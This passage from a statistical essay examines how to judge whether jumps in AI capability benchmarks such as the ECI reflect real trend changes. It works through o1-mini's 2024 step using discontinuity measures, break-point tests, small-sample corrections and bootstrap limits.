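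The analyst would therefore need to apply the same rule for which models count throughout the period. One solution is to hold size constant. Zhang and colleagues do this in a separate statistical model that estimates the 0.98 quantile from both release date and number of parameters. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated quantile rises from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on MATH Level 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. This works for open-weight models, but companies usually keep the number of parameters in closed models secret.

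A quantile by date would also differ from the frontier, because it describes how well the top few per cent of new releases do at a given time, while the frontier includes older models that are still unbeaten.

### When the top 2% matter

Ignoring a few exceptional models helps when the aim is to predict what a competent developer can achieve, but it is a weakness when the concern is the most capable system in existence. In that case, the models above the curve are the ones to examine, because a single model that can find serious security flaws, for example, could matter even if 98% of its contemporaries can't.

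A breakthrough is also hard to distinguish from a fluke on the day of release. Zhang and colleagues point out that other developers usually reproduce a broadly useful improvement, while a fluke stays isolated. But a real advance can also be isolated until others catch up, and it took 130 days for a developer outside OpenAI to beat o1-mini.

A compromise is to report a group of leading models instead of a single winner. For each entry on SWE-bench Verified, Xu and colleagues calculated the range of ranks it held in at least 80% of the random draws. Starting from the top, they put entries in the same tier as long as all their ranges shared at least one rank. The leading tier contained 13 of the 173 entries. The two tied leaders each came first in about 30% of the draws, and the third-placed entry did so in 26%. With ranges that cover 95% of the draws, the tier grows to 24 entries, so its size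 depends on how cautious the analyst is.

An average of the top few scores is easier to calculate and depends less on any one model. On the ECI, the three best scores averaged 161.0 when Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026. Claude Opus 5 joined the top three in July and raised the average to 161.9, while the frontier stayed flat. The average can still be too high, because models reach the top few partly through luck. It also understates what the best model can do when that model is far ahead.

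## How to tell whether a step is real

Every record raises the frontier on its release day, so in one sense every step is real. People who call a step a breakthrough usually mean that the trend itself changed. It helps to separate three claims:

- One-day rise: the frontier was higher after the release than before it. This is true of every record, apart from errors in the scores.
- Level shift: the trend line jumped on some date and then went on rising at its old rate from the higher level.
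- Slope change: the trend line has risen at a different rate since some date.

A trend can have a level shift and a slope change at once. If the line before date *T* is *a* + *bt*, the line after it is

*a* + *bt* + *J* + *m*(*t* − *T*)

where *J* is the height of the level shift and *m* is the change in slope. Suppose the trend has been rising by 6 points a year and stands at 100 on date *T*. The frontier then develops as follows:

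| What happened on date *T* | That day | A year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lucky model, 5 points above the trend | 105 | 106 | 112 |
| Level shift of 5 points | 105 | 111 | 117 |
| Slope change to 14 points a year | 100 | 114 | 128 |

On the day a model sets a record, nobody can tell whether it was lucky or marks a level shift. A slope change isn't visible at first, but it eventually has the largest effect.

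An analyst can test a large step in four stages:

1. Write down a smooth null model, meaning a description of progress in which nothing special happened.
2. Work out how often that model would produce a step this large, given how often labs release models and how much scores scatter.
3. Convert the step into years of progress at the earlier rate.
4. Repeat the exercise with different bins, labs and release dates.

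The obvious candidate in the ECI data is o1-mini's step of 6.6 points in September 2024.

### o1-mini against a steady trend

The linear drift model can serve as the null, with progress at the earlier rate of 6 points a year. Labs released 85 models in the data after GPT-4, up to and including the day of o1-mini's release. That is about 57 a year, so the average gain per release is *c* = 0.106 points. With Gumbel noise of scale *b* and α = e^(−*c*/*b*), the share of steps taller than δ is

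1 / (1 − α + α*e*^(δ/*b*))

With a noise scale of two points, the earlier estimate for the whole series, about one step in 26 would be taller than 6.6 points. The chance of at least one such step among the five records from Claude 3 Opus to o1-mini is then about 18%, which is unremarkable. But that estimate uses data that include o1-mini. The four steps before it averaged just under one point, which suggests a noise scale of about one. At that scale, only one step in 690 would be so tall. Whether the step looks real therefore depends almost entirely on the noise scale chosen, and four small steps are a poor basis for choosing it.

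Prediction intervals are a second check. In its September 2026 update, Epoch AI gave each of its two trend lines a band that should contain the next record 90% of the time. When o1-mini came out, the non-reasoning line was at 132.6 and its band ran from 127.3 to 137.7. The model scored 136.6, which is inside that band.

The next record, o1, scored 142.7 in December 2024, above the top of the band at 139.2. If o1-mini had landed four points above an unchanged trend by luck, the trend would have taken seven or eight months to catch up, and a long plateau would have been likely. Instead, o1 added another 6.0 points after 96 days. The evidence against the old trend therefore comes more from o1 than from o1-mini. This comparison is made in hindsight, because Epoch fitted the non-reasoning line to models released as late as February 2025.

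### Years of earlier progress

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how that research group looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology, in measures such as ship size. Its formula for the size of a jump is

discontinuity = step ÷ past yearly rate − years since the previous data point

Suppose a technology had been improving by two units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago. A new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and it took five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Subtracting the five years ensures that a long pause followed by only the expected progress doesn't count as a jump.

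AI Impacts usually calculates the past rate from the first and last points of the earlier trend, not from a fitted line. For o1-mini, the result depends heavily on where that earlier trend begins:

| Earlier trend | Points a year | o1-mini's step | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, September 2026 data | 3.0 | 6.6 | 2.0 years |
| Epoch's rate for non-reasoning models | 6 | 6.6 | 0.9 years |
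| Gopher (December 2021) to Gemini 1.5 Pro, Epoch's earlier data | 11.5 | 4.1 | 3 weeks |

At 6 points a year, the step equals about 13 months of progress, minus the 84 days since the previous record. The bottom row is low partly because the earlier data begin with a few weak models from late 2021, which makes the past rate look fast. The bottom row also includes the misdated Gemini 1.5 Pro, which shrinks the step.

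AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it represents at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it represents at least a hundred. No step on the ECI comes near either threshold. At 6 points a year, a model would have to gain 60 points at once to reach the lower one, and the frontier has gained 36 in total since GPT-4. The thresholds suit technologies with decades or centuries of data, so for AI, converting a step into years of progress is more useful than applying the labels.

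Two of AI Impacts' other rules are also useful here. First, a researcher judges whether each jump is "robust", meaning that it clearly departs from an established trend and not just from a line that already fitted the data badly. Only five records came before o1-mini, four of them from a period of 16 weeks, so there was hardly an established trend to depart from. Second, AI Impacts doesn't assume after one jump that progress will stay faster. It generally starts a new trend only at the third point, after two jumps in a row. By that rule, the expected rate would not have changed until o1 followed o1-mini.

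### Other bins, labs and dates

The step holds up fairly well when the bins change. On a quarterly chart, the last two quarters of 2024 have the largest rises in the series. The step is more sensitive to dates, since using Epoch's earlier date for Gemini 1.5 Pro would cut it from 6.6 points to 4.0. Without OpenAI's models, the one-day rise becomes a series of smaller steps over the following months.

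That last result is compatible with a level shift that reached other labs later. Some labs released similar models with and without reasoning within weeks of each other, so we can compare them without a trend line. DeepSeek-V3 came out on 26 December 2024 and scored 133.1. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base, came out 25 days later and scored 139.7, a gain of 6.6 points, which is the same as o1-mini's step. Google's gain was only 1 point, from 135.2 for Gemini 2.0 Flash in December to 136.2 for its "Thinking" version in January. Reasoning could evidently produce a jump of several points, but it didn't always do so.

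### Epoch's two joined lines

Epoch AI has looked for changes in the ECI trend three times, with different methods. In the first analysis, which used data up to December 2025, it fitted two straight lines that met at a breakpoint. Of 5,000 possible dates for the break, 8 April 2024 gave the smallest squared errors. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it.

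Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch also penalised extra parameters. The Akaike criterion, where lower is better, fell from 48.8 for one line to 43.6 for two. The Bayesian criterion, which penalises extra parameters more heavily here, fell from 50.4 to 47.0. These drops are moderate evidence for a break. Epoch's 90% interval for the ratio of the two slopes runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date of the break runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024.

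This interval ends before o1-mini came out, possibly because the fitted lines have to meet. Joined lines can't show a level shift, so if the real trend jumps, they can only approximate the jump by starting to climb early. Epoch's two later lines show how large this effect can be. On 12 September 2024, the reasoning line is 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line. Extended backwards, it crosses the non-reasoning line in early February, seven months before the first reasoning model. A joined fit with a break in the spring of 2024 is therefore compatible with a jump that autumn.

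The fit also provides very little evidence about the earlier period, because only six of its 17 records come before the break, and four of those date from December 2021 to March 2022. Epoch advises caution with scores from before 2023. The score for one of those early records, Megatron-Turing NLG, has an interval of 33 points.

### Eight curves and four measures

For its April 2026 report, Epoch AI compared more shapes, eight in total: a single line, separate lines for reasoning and other models, an automatic choice between one line and two joined lines, and five smooth curves that bend upwards. The most extreme of these curves, a hyperbola, reaches infinity on a finite date.

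Epoch judged the curves by how well they forecast. It fitted each curve to the early part of a series, measured its errors on models from the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. This is a fairer test than comparing fits to the same data, because a flexible curve that follows the noise will forecast badly.

The separate lines did best on the ECI, on the logarithm of METR's time horizon and on an index of mathematics benchmarks. Several upward-bending curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch couldn't settle on one growth rate. The ranking held under all four ways of preparing the data, but Epoch says its check on the ranking was approximate, not a formal test.

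The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no clear break, and a single straight line forecast it best. It tests models on unusual machine learning problems, with five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Either progress on such tasks didn't speed up, or there was too little data to detect it, since the series covers only about a year before reasoning models. The three measures that showed a break concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and labs can easily train on the results. Epoch warns that the speed-up may be less general than its headline suggests.

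The rates of 14 and 6 points a year come from the September 2026 update, which uses the same split with newer scores. The main weakness of both analyses is that Epoch chose the groups after seeing what happened. In the update, Epoch lists seven early reasoning models by hand and treats every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. Epoch admits in the report that the division isn't clean, because labs began to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer at about the same time.

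### Letting the data choose the date

An analyst can avoid choosing the groups by testing every possible break date. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures how well AI systems choose research experiments, does this with a Chow test. At each release date with at least three models on either side, it fits separate lines before and after that don't have to meet. If *S*₁ is the sum of squared errors for a single line, *S*₂ the sum for two lines and *n* the number of models, the test statistic is

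*F* = ((*S*₁ − *S*₂)/2) / (*S*₂/(*n* − 4))

The break goes where *F* is largest. The same scan of the 18 ECI records puts the break at o1-mini, where *F* is 53. The table compares this result with a single line and with the best pair of joined lines.

| Fit to the 18 records | Break | Points a year before | Points a year after | Jump | Squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | – | 13.6 | 13.6 | – | 166.7 |
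| Two joined lines | 29 Feb 2024 | 0.7 | 15.8 | 0 | 30.9 |
| Two separate lines | 12 Sep 2024 | 2.3 | 14.2 | 8.1 | 19.3 |

A constant rate of progress since GPT-4 fits badly, but breaks at other dates also fit much better than a constant rate. A break at Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives an *F* of 35 and one at GPT-4o gives 32, although neither was a reasoning model. Significance tables for *F* don't apply, because they are valid only if the analyst chose the date in advance.

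A break test needs placebo dates, on which nothing special happened. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026) tested for breaks in the relationship between AI innovation and public response during 2022, using four months with famous events and eight without. The strongest break was in February, a placebo month, and the month of ChatGPT's launch ranked 11th of 12. An analyst who had tested only the four months with famous events might have attributed a break in any of them to that month's event.

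The result should also reflect uncertainty about the date of the break. *TasteVal* chooses the break again in each resample when it calculates how fast progress was afterwards. Fixing the date at 11 December 2025 narrows the interval for the doubling time to between 2.3 and 4.8 months, but only because it treats the date as certain.

### How much depends on GPT-4

The ECI result depends heavily on one model, GPT-4, which came out almost a year before the next record and so strongly affects the slope of any line fitted to the early records. Leaving it out raises the slope of Epoch's non-reasoning line from 6.4 to 10.8 points a year. The slope of the reasoning line stays at 14.2, so the speed-up shrinks from a factor of 2.2 to 1.3.

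The level shift is more robust than the slope change, which is the headline finding of Epoch's update. The gap between the two lines on the day of o1-mini's release is 4.7 points with GPT-4 and 4.9 without it.

Leaving out GPT-4 removes a real record, and the ECI line then gives no information about 2023. The older data don't settle what the normal rate was before then. Up to Claude 3 Opus, the frontier rose by about 4 points a year if the series starts with GPT-3.5 in March 2022, and by about 10 if it starts with Gopher three months earlier.

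### What a handful of records can decide

Krakauer fitted growth curves to only seven to ten points on each benchmark's frontier, and the results show how easily a small sample can mislead. Most of the choices between a line and a logistic S-curve were close, but the S-curve looked decisively better on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, with an Akaike value of 16.7 compared with 29.6 for the line.

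That comparison rests on eight points, and the S-curve has four parameters. For small samples, statisticians usually add a correction to the Akaike value:

2*k*(*k* + 1) / (*n* − *k* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of points and *k* is the number of quantities in the fit, including the size of the noise. With eight points, the correction is 30 for the S-curve and 6 for the line. The corrected values are 46.7 and 35.6, which makes the line the better model by this measure, as it is on the other four benchmarks. The reason is that eight points are too few to support a curve with four parameters, not that progress is linear. Linear progress couldn't last long, because scores stop at 100%. Krakauer calls conclusions from such small samples provisional.

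With the same correction applied to the 18 ECI records, two separate lines still beat a single line by 27 and the joined lines by about 4, which modestly supports a jump over a bend. Without GPT-4, the separate lines and a single straight line of 15.8 points a year score within a tenth of a point of each other. The records therefore show clearly that the frontier rose faster after early 2024 than during GPT-4's long lead, but they are much less clear about whether it jumped that September.

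### Resampling a maximum

Epoch's first analysis calculated its intervals with a bootstrap. This method draws many new samples from the data, each the same size as the original and with repeats allowed, and recalculates the result for each one. The spread of these results estimates the uncertainty. The method works well for averages but can fail for maxima.

*Counterexamples to the Bootstrap* proves this for values drawn evenly between zero and an unknown upper limit. The largest value in the sample is the natural estimate of that limit, and it always falls a little short. In a bootstrap resample of *n* values, however, the largest value is exactly the same as in the original sample with probability

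1 − (1 − 1/*n*)^*n*

which approaches 63% as *n* grows. The bootstrap therefore suggests a 63% chance that the estimate has no error at all, when the real chance is zero. More data don't help.

Epoch resampled its 149 models with replacement and built a new frontier each time. Any given record was missing from about 37% of the resamples, and no resample could add a better model, so the resampled frontiers were never above the actual one. Epoch also resampled the 17 records, and two lines fit better than one by the Akaike criterion in 90% of those samples. But each sample contains only about 11 different records on average, and the comparison treats repeats as independent data points.

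The proof covers a single maximum, not a line through 17 of them, so it doesn't show how wrong Epoch's intervals are or in which direction. Using much smaller resamples usually solves the problem for a maximum, but with 17 records there is little room to shrink them. The intervals in the September update avoid this particular problem because they come from resampling benchmark scores while keeping the set of models fixed.

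### Testing the test

A better check is to test the method on simulated data in which the truth is known. Ho and colleagues did this for an early version of the ECI. They simulated 600 models over ten years, with 30 benchmarks that became steadily harder, and gave each model scores on a quarter of the benchmarks. In some simulations, the rate of progress doubled at the start of 2027. They then estimated the models' capabilities from the scores, fitted two lines to the frontier and flagged an acceleration if the second line was steep enough compared with the first.

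With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months if the acceleration affected all models. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, which roughly quadrupled when noise rose from half the normal level to four times that level. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

When simulated progress was steady, the method still raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. If an analyst initially thinks an acceleration is 50% likely, an alarm raises that probability only to 1/(1 + 0.38), or 72%, even if the method never misses a real acceleration.

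On the real data, the method put a break in April 2024, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterward, just below the threshold of two that Ho and colleagues had set. They call their method ad hoc and recommend it only for flagging possible accelerations that need other evidence. Epoch's joined-line analysis uses much the same technique on much of the same data, so its similar date and ratio do not independently confirm the result.

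### Waiting for later releases

The best evidence comes from models released after a step is proposed, since nobody could have chosen the groups or the break date to suit them. For example, METR first estimated that models' time horizons doubled every seven months, and added that the pace might have been faster since 2024. According to *METR Time Horizons*, only six models supported that suggestion. Later releases confirmed it, with a doubling time of about three and a half months for models from 2024 onwards.

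The opposite forecast, that progress would level off, has fared less well so far. In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* fitted S-curves to the same time horizons. Its projection nearly matches METR's exponential trend until July 2026 and then levels off, so the data available in February gave little basis for choosing between them. The ECI, a different measure, shows no such plateau. Its frontier rose from 162 in June to 174 in November, though the two scores come from slightly different versions of the index.

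A step is hardest to judge when it depends on a single model far above the trend. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, scored well above the earlier trend on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year when the trend is split at Claude Opus 4.5. But the later Claude Opus 4.7 was back near the old line. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd points out that one strong result can come from an unusually large increase in training compute that a lab can't sustain. That would produce a step without a lasting change in slope.

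Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, is the newest case. Epoch's reasoning line, extended to that day, is at 167.9, and the top of its 90% band is at 173.9. The model's score of 174 is right at the edge of that band, though it comes from a later version of the index. If the score is a one-off, the old trend will not reach 174 until about April 2027, and the frontier should rise little before then. New records would stay about six points above the old line after a level shift, and the gap would widen after a slope change.
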